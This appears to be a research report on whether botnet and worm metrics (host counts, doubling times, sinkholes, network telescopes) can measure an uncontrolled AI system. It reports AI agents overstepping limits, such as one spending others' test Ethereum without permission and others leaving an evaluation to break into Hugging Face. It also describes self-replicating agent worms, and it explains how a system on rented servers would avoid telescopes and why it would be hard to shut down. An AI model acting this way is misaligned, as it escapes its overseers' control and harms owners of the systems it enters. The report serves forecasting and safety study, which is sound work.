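# Which malware outbreak metrics transfer to uncontrolled AI systems and which break down

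## What outbreak metrics measure and what an uncontrolled AI system might look like

Malware is software that runs on a computer, called the host, without the owner's consent. A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. A botnet is a set of infected computers that carry out the instructions of one operator, who may use them to send spam, steal passwords or flood a website with traffic. Some operators built their botnets by releasing a worm.

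In the simplest botnets, the malware on a newly infected host looks up an internet address written into its code and connects to a command server, the machine that gives infected hosts their instructions. The operator changes the instructions there, and the hosts pick them up the next time they connect. If a court or a domain registrar gives defenders control of the address, they can point it at a sinkhole, a machine of their own that receives the connections that would have gone to the command server and can log where each one comes from. A sinkhole is often part of a takedown, a coordinated action that cuts infected hosts off from whoever commands them. A takedown does not usually remove the malware, so the hosts stay infected until somebody cleans or replaces them.

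Four metrics come out of this work:

- Infection counts: how many hosts run the malware, either over the botnet's whole lifetime (its footprint) or active and reachable at one moment (its live population).
- Spread rates: how fast the number of infected hosts grows, often given as a doubling time.
- Sinkhole visibility: how much of a botnet investigators can see from the connections its hosts make to a sinkhole.
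- Persistence after takedown: how long hosts stay infected once the operator can no longer reach them.

Botnets also appear in warnings about what AI systems might do. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned of a swarm of AI agents (language models set up to act through software tools) more capable than those of that summer. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with ..." (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, 2026). The obvious metric for a forecaster estimating the probability of such an event is the number of infected computers.

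### How a forecasting question resolves

A forecasting question asks for the probability that an event will happen by a stated date. Its author also writes resolution criteria, the conditions for a yes or no answer, and names a resolution source, the publication or body whose statement determines that answer. When the date arrives, someone reads the source, applies the criteria and scores the forecasts.

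The question "Will an AI system infect 10,000 computers before 2028?" is naive, although its number and date make it look easy to settle.

A criminal group could also let an AI agent run its attacks. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security firm Symantec captured the instructions for such an agent, using a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), the instructions covered about 74 tools, some of them for managing botnets, and allowed up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval. The decoy did not execute the tools, so the capture is not evidence that the agent infected any machines. But if such an agent reached 10,000 machines, the question would resolve yes, even though people had chosen its goal and took the proceeds.

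An AI system that nobody can stop could run on servers it pays for without infecting any computers, and the question would then resolve no. The question can therefore resolve yes when a human is firmly in control and no when nobody is, which makes it a poor test for loss of control. It also doesn't specify whether the 10,000 computers are a footprint (all those ever infected) or a live population (those infected at one time), or who would count them, though these are lesser problems.

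### Two meanings of lost control

"Out of control" can mean outside the victims' control or outside anyone's control, and malware research mostly dealt with the first. The owners of the computers in a botnet did not agree to run it and often do not know that they do, but its operator usually still controls it. A worm that its creators have abandoned, as happened with Conficker, keeps running with nobody in command. Infection metrics were built for botnets with an operator, where the count measures how many of other people's computers the operator has taken over.

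The AI debate is about the second meaning. In this report, an uncontrolled AI system is one that keeps running and acting although no person or organisation can direct or stop it. Official definitions are similar but differ in how much they require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires less. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but does not require that the loss be hard to reverse. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal requires less still. It covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond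 the scope its operators intended, according to a review of definitions by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Apollo Research.

The definitions differ enough to change the answer to a forecasting question. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in internal training needed funds to pay a fee on a test network for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, it found a wallet that strangers had left open and spent the tokens in it without OpenAI's permission. The tokens have no value outside testing. This looks like a loss of control under the senators' wording, but it plainly is not one under the wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Stix and colleagues argue that the lack of a workable definition could prevent accurate forecasts of loss of control and cause false alarms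 over lesser events.

The same disagreement appears in press coverage of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, counts this among "significant loss of control events" that are already happening. Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026) objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word suggests that the companies could do little about them. Both have a point. OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended, so for a while nobody was directing the agents. But they came out of OpenAI's own evaluation, and the company could intervene once it knew. The lack of supervision was serious, but the agents were not uncontrolled in the sense defined above.

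Whether outbreak metrics apply also depends on how control was lost. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates adversarial cases, in which an AI system works against human control, from accidental ones. Accidental cases include societies that depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer agree to switch it off. Such societies have no infected hosts or loose copies to count, so outbreak metrics don't apply. The metrics could be used, if at all, for systems that run on particular machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people might release such a system deliberately. Whoever released it would control it at first but might later lose control.

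### Four features of the threat model

A threat model describes in advance what an adversary could do. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), an influential early threat model for AI systems that keep themselves running, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system capable of this could, among other things, make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use it to obtain more computing power. The definition deliberately leaves out the ability to escape from a developer, since someone might already have leaked or stolen the model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later wrote their own threat models. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) finds that all of these threat models include acquiring resources, self-replication (setting up a working copy on another machine without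 human help) and self-improvement.

Four features of this threat model matter for the outbreak metrics, because each differs from the malware on which researchers developed them.

An uncontrolled AI system may run on very few hosts, all rented in the ordinary way. A botnet operator gains from having many hosts, since each adds bandwidth or another victim. A capable language model instead needs a few powerful machines with specialised processors (GPUs). Most home computers lack these processors, but anyone with an account and a means of payment can rent them.

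**Adaptive behaviour.** An AI agent can try another method when one fails, whereas a classic worm repeats the method its author gave it. In the experiments reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents found a different weakness on each new target without any instructions about it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies which avoid detection better, or earn more, would outcompete the rest. If so, the copies that investigators find would be a poor sample of those that exist.

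**Financial self-support.** The system pays its own bills. A botnet operator spends little on stolen computing power, but a system that rents its computing power must keep earning money or it stops. Partial examples exist. Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”* (2026) reports that AI agents on the platform iLands must pay for their own computing power, and that by September 2026 the platform had deactivated 173 of them after their money ran out. A company runs iLands, so those agents are not uncontrolled.

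**Goal pursuit.** The system works towards some end over many steps and uses hosts, money and copies to achieve it. This describes behaviour and assumes nothing about an inner life. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model in a loop of planning, acting and observing, and uses "planning" only for output that would count as planning if a person produced it. Goal pursuit matters for measurement because it makes spreading optional. The system may stop at four servers if four are enough for its goal, whereas a worm copies itself wherever it can.

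These four features describe a threat model, not an observed system. News coverage up to early December 2026 describes no AI system that combines all four and that nobody can stop. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems and out of their own test environments, but that full escape remained hypothetical. In November, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's idea that superintelligence might be behind a run of technology outages, but IBTimes UK reported that investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

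However, a record with no incidents is reliable only if incidents would be detected. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. A system on four rented servers might be easier to overlook than a botnet of a million machines.

### A hypothetical four-server system

A single concrete example helps in testing each metric. The following system is hypothetical, and no investigator has found anything like it.

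The system runs on four rented servers with eight GPUs each, under three customer accounts, one of which holds two servers. Each server runs its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. On each server, a controller agent assigns work to 30 subagents. The system earns enough to pay the rent, and no person gives it instructions. A hosting company could switch off any server it rents out, but nobody has connected the three accounts or worked out that no human customer is behind them, so nobody can currently stop the whole system.

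Air and colleagues ran an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters on two GPUs, so a server with eight could run a larger model or many subagents at once.

How big is this system? It depends on the unit.

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Infected hosts | 0 |
| Customer accounts | 3 |
| Servers | 4 |
| Active units | 4 |
| GPUs | 32 |
| Agents, controllers included | 124 |

An active unit is one running AI system that can help add more. A controller and its subagents count as one unit because subagents are mostly a way of dividing up work. In several experiments by Air and colleagues, the agent that broke into a machine started a second agent to copy the model across, because a single agent risked filling up its context, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Those two agents would count as one unit.

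### Three questions for every metric

**Do the counted units exist, and can an observer tell them apart?** The four-server system has no infected hosts. It does have subagents, but a controller can start one and end it a minute later, and all the subagents on a server use the same model. Anyone with a list of the servers can easily tell them apart.

A forecasting question needs a source that publishes, so it matters who can observe an uncontrolled AI system without its cooperation. The hosting company knows that an account exists, how much it pays and how heavily it uses the servers. Forecasters won't learn any of this unless the company recognises that an uncontrolled AI system is using the account and reports it.

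Outbreak metrics were never meant to measure loss of control, so a higher number does not necessarily mean less control. When a botnet grows from 10,000 hosts to a million, its victims are worse off, but its operator may control it as firmly as before. In the invented system, going from 120 subagents to 240 would get more work done, but there would still be four servers to switch off. Adding a fifth server under a fourth account would make the system harder to stop, because there would be one more machine to find. Air and colleagues note that stopping an agent that spreads on its own means disabling every copy.

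Even there, the number of copies is only loosely linked to how hard the system is to deal with. As *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* pointed out in 2023, copies could spend spare money on running faster or training a better successor instead of multiplying. The count would then stay flat while the system became harder to deal with. A metric that doesn't track this difficulty may still be a fair measure of harm, provided that the forecasting question built on it is about harm.

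## Infection counts: what studies of botnet size found

In the mid-2000s, researchers disagreed about how large botnets were. Some had measured botnets of up to 350,000 computers, while others found that the effective size rarely exceeded a few thousand. Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007) attributed much of the disagreement to the lack of a proper definition of "botnet size".

The botnets that Rajab and colleagues studied took their orders over Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a text-chat system. An infected computer, or bot, joined a chat channel and waited for the operator to post a command. Over 300 days, the researchers used decoy computers to collect 1,400 different malicious programs, of which 1,058 were IRC bot programs. They ran the programs in isolation to learn which channels each one tried to join. A tracker, which was a program that behaved like an infected computer, then joined the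 channels and recorded who else was there. Together, the tracker and the decoys gathered logs from 472 channels.

Rajab and colleagues used the identities in the logs to work out each botnet's footprint and live population. They kept the two separate because a footprint measures how widely an infection has spread, while a live population measures how many machines would carry out a command sent now. One botnet had a footprint of 48,500 bots but never more than 3,000 online at once. The largest footprints exceeded 100,000, yet live populations were normally a few thousand, because command servers could hold a limited number of connections and bots kept joining and leaving.

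Even the footprint depended on whether bots were counted by their user ID in the channel or by IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. The largest botnets exceeded 450,000 bots by ID but came to around 100,000 by IP address. All the botnets together had 1,153,371 IDs and 426,279 addresses, and neither total accounted for computers that belonged to more than one botnet.

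Only 52% of the botnets revealed their members' identities. For the others, Rajab and colleagues checked whether name servers, which translate domain names into internet addresses, had recently looked up the botnets' command servers. A recent lookup is evidence that at least one computer using that name server was infected, but it doesn't show how many were. They found recent lookups on 11% of the 800,000 name servers they probed, and warned that this did not mean 11% of computers were infected.

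One reason for the high ID counts was cloning, in which an operator orders each bot to open extra connections to a chat server, each with its own ID. In 20 botnets with a combined footprint of about 130,000 bots, Rajab and colleagues counted 2,383,500 clones, or about 18 per bot. Operators also moved bots temporarily from one botnet to another, so the same machine could appear in two footprints. The researchers asked whether a count of botnet members is a count of compromised machines. The same question applies to a count of AI agents when one controller starts 30 subagents on a single server.

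### Ten days inside the Torpig botnet

Researchers got a much better view of Torpig, which stole bank logins and card numbers, by taking over its command channel for ten days (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009, *Your Botnet is My Botnet*).

To find its command server, each host infected with Torpig calculated a list of domain names from the current date and tried them in order until a server gave a valid reply. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked out the calculation and found that the operators had not yet registered the names for the coming weeks. The researchers registered some of those names themselves. From 25 January 2009, infected hosts contacted the researchers' server every 20 minutes. The server acknowledged each message but sent no instructions.

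Each message contained an identifier that Torpig usually calculated from the model and serial number of the computer's hard disk. Restarting the computer or changing its IP address did not alter this identifier, so it was a far better basis for a count than a name in a chat channel.

Stone-Gross and colleagues still had to correct their count of 180,835 identifiers. In 2,079 cases, messages with the same identifier contained different details, such as the operating system, which suggested that different machines shared it. Using those details to separate the machines raised the count to 182,914. They then removed 40 hosts that appeared to be virtual machines (simulated computers, which malware researchers often use) and 74 that sent requests no real Torpig host would send, leaving 182,800 infected hosts.

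| What Stone-Gross and colleagues counted | Number |
|---|---|
| IP addresses over ten days | 1,247,642 |
| Infected hosts over ten days | 182,800 |
| IP addresses on a median day | 182,058 |
| New infections during the ten days | 49,294 |
| Infected hosts online at once (median) | 49,272 |

All of these numbers describe the same botnet in the same ten days. The question of whether Torpig had more than a million members would resolve yes by IP address and no by host. With a threshold of 100,000, it would resolve yes by footprint and no by live population. The daily address count is close to the ten-day footprint only because two errors offset each other. One day is too short to catch every host, which lowers the count, and some hosts use several addresses in a day, which raises it.

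The researchers had registered domains to cover the period until 15 February, but they lost contact with the botnet on 4 February. Torpig had been installed on the victims' computers by another piece of malware, Mebroot, whose command servers the criminals still controlled. They used Mebroot to distribute a new version of Torpig that calculated different domain names. The infected computers then stopped contacting the researchers, so the count collapsed even though nobody had cleaned them.

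### Why IP addresses count too many machines, and too few

Internet providers often give a customer a temporary IP address and later replace it. An infected computer that gets a new address every day can look like seven or eight computers over a week of observation. One computer in the Torpig botnet used 694 addresses in ten days.

Shared addresses cause undercounting instead. A home or office router usually gives all the computers behind it a single public address, so several infected machines look like one. Among the Torpig hosts on private networks, Stone-Gross and colleagues found 9,336 that shared 2,753 addresses. Counting addresses would have missed about 70% of these machines.

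The two errors don't reliably cancel out, because providers differ. Germany had 13.35 addresses for every Torpig host, compared with 2.9 in the United States. Italy and Germany looked like the worst-affected countries when counted by address, but the United States had the most infected hosts.

A shorter observation period reduces the overcount. For Torpig, hourly counts of addresses and hosts differed by only 1.3%, but daily counts differed by 36.5%. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), which compares infections across internet providers, cites earlier research showing that changing addresses start to distort counts after 24 hours. The Torpig figures suggest that the distortion can start sooner. But a short period misses every computer that is switched off at the time.

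Böck, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, offer a correction for longer periods. Suppose that customers of a provider keep each address for *d* days and that researchers watch for *T* days. A host will then show an average of (*d* + *T*)/*d* addresses, so the estimated number of hosts is

hosts = addresses × *d* / (*d* + *T*).

If *d* is one day and *T* is seven, each host appears under eight addresses, because the week usually starts and ends while a host is partway through using an address, so 800 addresses would mean about 100 hosts. Böck and colleagues calculate this separately for each provider's network, using measurements of how long addresses last there, and add a confidence interval. For observations over 28 days, they estimate that the method is 51.6% more accurate than the best earlier techniques for the Hajime botnet and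 69.1% more accurate for Mirai. The method does not correct for several hosts sharing one address.

Identifiers in the malware help with counting infections only if they stay the same over time. Hajime bots generate a new one each time they restart. Over eight months in 2022 and 2023, *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) recorded 2,127,232 Hajime identifiers and 881,616 IP addresses, although average daily counts were only about 14,000 to 18,000 bots.

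In December 2025, the Chinese security laboratory QiAnXin XLab registered a command address used by Kimwolf, a botnet made up mainly of Android TV boxes, and received connections from its infected devices. *Kimwolf Exposed* (2025) reports about 2.7 million IP addresses over three days, with daily counts between 1.36 million and 1.83 million. It warns that address counts alone cannot establish the number of infected devices, but its headline refers to "1.8 Million Infected Devices". A forecasting question on whether Kimwolf exceeded two million would have resolved yes using the three-day total and no using any of the daily counts.

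In 2011, eWeek reported on a study by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that found strong incentives to exaggerate botnet sizes and argued that size alone was a poor guide to danger. A year earlier, Ollmann, of the security firm Damballa, had similarly argued that the total number of infected machines did not establish the threat a particular botnet posed.

### What to count in an AI system

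Better identifiers solved most of the Torpig counting problem because everyone agreed that the unit to count was the infected computer. With an AI system, it is unclear what the unit should be. Torpig's identifier would also work poorly on rented servers. Many of these are virtual machines, and virtual machines with the same standard settings produced the same Torpig identifier, so a tally could count several servers as one.

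*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) introduces the active unit, a running AI system that can help add more such systems, for a mathematical model of how populations of AI agents grow. Each unit includes a model, tools, memory and a computing budget. A new unit can be a copy of an existing one or a recruited AI system that was already running, and Crawley and Tanaka cite the Hugging Face attack as an example of recruitment.

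Crawley and Tanaka reject machines, processes (running programs) and API calls as units. An API call is a request that a program sends to a model on a company's servers. Copying a model's parameters, obtaining computing power or restarting a system adds a unit only if it results in another active system that can help add more.

The paper gives three precedents for this choice. Some botnet models distinguish a compromised machine from one that has connected to the botnet's command structure. In tests of self-replication, researchers check whether a new copy can repeat the task that created it. And software for running agents often separates the controller from the environment where it works and from the stored record of its activity. Such an agent may use several machines, or start and stop many processes, and still be one system.

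The copies in Air and colleagues' experiments pass the test because a successful copy could attack a new target and set up another copy. A machine that only held the model's files would not count.

The hypothetical four-server system has at least ten members if a forecaster counts its 32 GPUs or its 120 subagents, but fewer than ten if the forecaster counts hosts, accounts or active units. It would meet a threshold of 100 only if the forecaster counted subagents.

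The choice also affects what looks like growth. The table shows three separate changes to the original system.

| Change | Hosts | GPUs | Accounts | Subagents | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 32 | 3 | 120 | 4 |
| Every controller doubles its subagents | 4 | 32 | 3 | 240 | 4 |
| One controller rents a fifth server for 30 more subagents | 5 | 40 | 3 | 150 | 4 |
| Two independent controllers replace the one on a server and share its subagents | 4 | 32 | 3 | 120 | 5 |

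If a question about whether the system will double in size were based on the number of "agents", doubling the subagents would resolve it as yes. The fifth server adds capacity, but a controller on one of the original servers directs everything that runs on the new one. Only the last change adds an active unit, and a hosting company would see no sign of it in its customer records.

One person can just as easily create many accounts. In early 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security firm Wiz gained access to the platform's database and found that about 17,000 people owned these agents, an average of 88 each. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), anyone could have registered millions more with a simple script, and the platform had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system.

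Active units avoid this kind of inflation, but they are harder to observe. An outsider would need to know whether a system can help add others, and can't learn that from its IP address or its bill. The definition also leaves room for judgement. Crawley and Tanaka count a controller and its internal subagents as one unit "when they act as one system", but count units that collaborate on the same task separately. If one of the four controllers in the example began to direct the other three, an observer could reasonably count one unit instead of four, even though the same software was still running on the same servers. A forecasting question that used active units would have to settle such cases in advance.

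### When host counts still work

Host counts remain useful when an AI system spreads by infecting other people's devices. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built such a worm for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) and ran it on a network of Linux, Windows and smart devices. The worm devises a separate attack for each target and runs open-weight models on the machines it compromises, so its computing power costs the attacker nothing.

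Each infected device has an owner who did not agree to run the worm, and investigators can in principle examine the device. The number of infected devices therefore measures harm to owners, as it does for an ordinary worm, although investigators would still have the usual problems estimating that number from IP addresses.

The number of infected devices can be larger than the number of AI systems. Guan and colleagues write that the worm uses compromised machines either to run its models or to extend its reach for further attacks. If 1,000 devices carried such a worm and only 50 of them could run a model, there might be 50 active AI systems, or fewer if some of those machines worked together as one. A forecaster could use the first figure to estimate how many owners had a problem, and the second to estimate how many places the worm could direct new attacks from.

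An AI system that runs only on rented servers has no infected hosts to count. Counting all its hosts instead requires distinguishing its servers from those of other customers. The servers' IP addresses belong to the hosting company and don't identify the software a customer runs.

An agent that calls a model through an API is even harder to count by host. The program that directs it can run on one small computer, while the model runs on the provider's machines, which also serve many other customers. Including those machines would make the count far too high, because they are not part of the agent in any useful sense. Leaving them out may give a count of one, even if the small computer runs dozens of separate agents. Crawley and Tanaka list the use of stolen API credentials as a way to add units. A system that already had a server could add units this way without acquiring another host or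 a GPU.

### Counting compute instead

A forecaster could measure the computing power a system uses instead of searching for the right unit to count. The hypothetical system has at most 768 GPU-hours a day (32 GPUs for 24 hours). This figure would rise if the system rented a fifth server, but not if each controller doubled its subagents. Hosting companies already record rented GPUs because they charge for them, and API providers similarly charge for tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes.

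Some evidence suggests that compute tracks the amount of work more closely than the number of agents does. Crawley and Tanaka analysed OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single agent and in groups of 4 and 16. Total output grew more slowly than the number of agents. On their fitted curves, 16 agents produced about four and a half times as many tokens as one agent in a test of exploiting known software flaws, and about seven times as many in a test of difficult web searches. The curves rest on only three group sizes, and OpenAI did not report how many trials it ran. Crawley and Tanaka also caution that some of the tokens may be duplicated or irrelevant.

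Compute is a weaker guide to what a system can do. In experiments by Air and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model running on a single GPU replicated in 33% of attempts, while a 122-billion-parameter model replicated in 6 to 19%. A system that switched to the smaller model could use less compute and spread more successfully. Chips and software also improve, so a GPU-hour threshold that seems high when someone writes a forecasting question may be low by the time the question resolves.

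A hosting company can easily total its customers' compute use, but it can't know an uncontrolled AI system's share until it has identified the system's accounts. For a forecasting question, compute is therefore most useful for measuring a system's scale after an investigation has found it, and would not help much in finding one.

### The same count under a different controller

Neither the number of infected hosts nor their compute shows who controls them, as the Torpig takeover illustrates. For ten days, the infected hosts sent their stolen data to university researchers instead of criminals, which made no difference to the number of infected hosts. Control was also divided, since the researchers ran the server that Torpig contacted while the criminals could still replace Torpig through Mebroot. Stone-Gross and colleagues also found 12 different build labels in the hosts' messages, which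 they took as a sign that several customers were paying for shares of the stolen data.

With AI agents, it is also hard to tell whether a person is acting. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, obtained credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on Moltbook. He told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one. A count of 1.5 million agents could therefore include people posing as agents, as well as agents following a person's orders.

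A count can still describe an incident's size, provided that the question has a separate condition for whether anyone controls the system and a source that can judge this. If a criminal took charge of all four controllers in the hypothetical system, it would no longer be an uncontrolled AI system, but none of its counts would change.

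## Spread rates: what network telescopes and growth models show

On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm, which attacked web servers running Microsoft software, infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, worked this out from connection attempts that the worm had sent to addresses where no computer existed, without access to any of the infected computers.

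Code Red left this trail because infected hosts generated random IP addresses and tried to break into whatever they found there. Many of those addresses were unused. A network telescope is a block of unused addresses with equipment that records everything sent to them. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact such an address, so a sudden rise in traffic from many different computers suggests a worm.

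The largest telescope in the Code Red study covered one in 256 of all internet addresses, so it received about the same share of the worm's attempts. If every copy scans at a similar rate, the number of attempts per hour is proportional to the number of infected hosts, so plotting it over time gives the shape of the worm's growth curve.

If researchers count the hosts that contact a telescope, a smaller telescope gives a later and flatter curve. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) shows this effect in data from a large telescope and two smaller networks with about 131,000 addresses between them. A Code Red host tried about 11 addresses a second, so on average it took about 23 seconds to reach the large telescope and would take about 50 minutes to reach one of the smaller networks. The count from the smaller networks therefore rises more slowly, although the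 outbreak is the same.

### The logistic model of a worm

In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002), Staniford, Paxson and Weaver modeled Code Red's growth with the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics in a population of limited size. They fitted it to the number of scans per hour, because that number rises as soon as infections do.

The model has three quantities. *N* is the number of vulnerable hosts, *a* is the share of them already infected, and *K* is the number of vulnerable hosts that one infected host can find and infect per hour at the start. As the outbreak goes on, a fraction *a* of the vulnerable hosts it finds already have the worm, so it infects only *K*(1 − *a*) new ones per hour. There are *Na* infected hosts, so the number of new infections in a short time *dt* is

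N da = (N a) K (1 − a) dt.

Dividing by *N* and *dt* gives

da/dt = K a (1 − a).

The solution is an S-shaped curve, a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))), where *T* is the time at which half the vulnerable hosts are infected. Early on, *a* is close to zero and 1 − *a* is close to one, so the equation reduces to da/dt = K a. The infected share then grows as e^(Kt), so its early doubling time is ln 2 / K, or about 0.69/K.

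*K* depends on how fast the worm scans and how common its targets are. A worm that tries 10 addresses a second makes 36,000 attempts an hour. If 300,000 vulnerable hosts are scattered over the internet's 4.3 billion addresses, about one address in 14,300 is a target, so the worm will find about 2.5 targets an hour. When Staniford and colleagues simulated a worm with these numbers, their best fit was *K* = 2.6.

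For the real Code Red, they estimated *K* at 1.8 per hour in July and 0.7 on 1 August, when the worm resumed spreading after a programmed pause. They concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in between. Address counts suggest a smaller drop. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown recorded about 275,000 infected addresses on 1 August, only 23% fewer than in July. By the end of that day, the worm had been spreading for up to ten hours longer than in July, which may partly explain the smaller drop.

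### Four measured outbreaks

Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, spread much faster than Code Red. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that each infected host initially infected seven others per minute and that the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds. Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within 10 minutes. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each target before sending its code, but Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no reply. An infected host could therefore send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average.

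After about three minutes, Slammer stopped following the logistic curve because its copies were competing for bandwidth. It also had a faulty random number generator, so many copies never tried the addresses that researchers were monitoring. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the telescopes still gave a good estimate of the worldwide scanning rate, but that the 74,856 infected addresses they recorded were a lower bound on the number of infections.

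Conficker, a worm that its creators later abandoned, began to spread on 21 November 2008. *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben, 2009) describes its first day. Before the outbreak, the telescope recorded at most 3,222 addresses an hour scanning for the service that Conficker attacked. On the first day, the hourly count rose along an S-curve and reached 114,911 between 5 pm and 6 pm UTC. Aben gives no doubling time, and one would be hard to extract for the earliest hours, when few hosts had the worm and ordinary scanning made up much of the traffic. A filter strict enough to pick out what was probably the first Conficker scan, at 01:44 UTC, also discarded 80% of all the scanning.

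The Conficker data have other gaps. Because of an apparent bug, the worm's random scans could reach only a quarter of internet addresses, and it also spread in ways that did not involve random scanning. Aben compared the telescope's records for 25 January 2009 with those of a sinkhole. The telescope recorded 1.27 million addresses and the sinkhole 1.51 million, but only 580,722 appeared in both. Scanning or connections unrelated to Conficker may explain some of the mismatch, but Aben warned that a significant share of infected hosts might be missing from both.

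Mirai spread among small internet-connected devices in 2016. According to Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, the infection started from a single address, doubled every 76 minutes in its early hours and had reached more than 65,000 devices by the end of the first day. These figures are consistent, since 16 doublings at that rate take just over 20 hours and turn one infected device into 65,536. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports a later peak of 600,000 infections.

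| Outbreak | Estimated K | ln 2 / K | Published doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 1.6 to 1.8 per hour | 23 to 26 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Code Red, August 2001 | 0.7 per hour | 59 minutes | none |
| Slammer, January 2003 | 7 per minute | 5.9 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Conficker, November 2008 | none | – | none |
| Mirai, August 2016 | none | – | 76 minutes |

The published doubling times for Code Red and Slammer match 1/K, the average time an infected host needs to infect one other, rather than the shorter ln 2 / K. The infected population would double in 1/K if newly infected hosts waited for the next round before they started scanning. In the logistic model they start immediately, so the population grows by a factor of about 2.7 in that time. A forecasting question with a doubling time in its resolution criteria should include the formula, because 1/K is 44% longer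 than ln 2 / K.

### Which assumptions hold for an AI system

The logistic model works for a worm like Code Red under four assumptions: the pool of vulnerable hosts is fixed and uniform, the worm scans at random, its code is small enough to send almost instantly, and a new copy takes negligible computing power to run.

For Code Red, the pool was servers with one particular flaw. An AI agent may find a different weakness on each machine, as the agents did in Air and colleagues' experiments. The number of vulnerable hosts then depends on the agent's skill, and nobody can count them in advance. *K* would vary too, since one break-in might take a minute and the next a day. For a system that rents its servers, the pool is whatever hosting companies have available rather than vulnerable hosts, and it changes as those companies build data centres and other customers come and go.

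Real worms also departed from the model. In *Conficker and Beyond*, Shin and Gu analysed nearly 25 million addresses of Conficker victims, which a sinkhole collected over eight days in January 2010. About 87% of the addresses were in three ranges of the address space. The logistic curve can still be a useful approximation for such a worm, as long as the worm keeps looking for the same kind of target.

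A network telescope has nothing to record if a system doesn't scan addresses at random. When the hypothetical four-server system rents a fifth server, it contacts a hosting company and sends nothing to the unused addresses that a telescope monitors. An agent that breaks into individually chosen machines would also leave little or no trace on a telescope.

Staniford and colleagues anticipated this problem when they described a "contagion" worm that would spread only over connections people were already making, such as visits to a website. It would spread much more slowly than Code Red but produce hardly any unusual traffic, and they argued that it could reach more than 10 million hosts. The fastest worms were also the easiest to measure, so the telescope record probably makes worms in general look faster than they are.

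### How long it takes to send a model

Slammer's 404 bytes take about three millionths of a second to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A language model with 122 billion parameters, the size of one that Air and colleagues used, takes up about 244 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it over the same connection takes about 33 minutes.

| What is sent | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
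|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 404 bytes | 32 millionths of a second | 3 millionths of a second |
| Code Red | about 4 kilobytes | 0.3 thousandths of a second | 0.03 thousandths of a second |
| Model with 27 billion parameters | 54 gigabytes | 72 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Model with 122 billion parameters | 244 gigabytes | 5.4 hours | 33 minutes |

These are minimum times for a connection running at full speed. Compressed models are smaller and would take less time.

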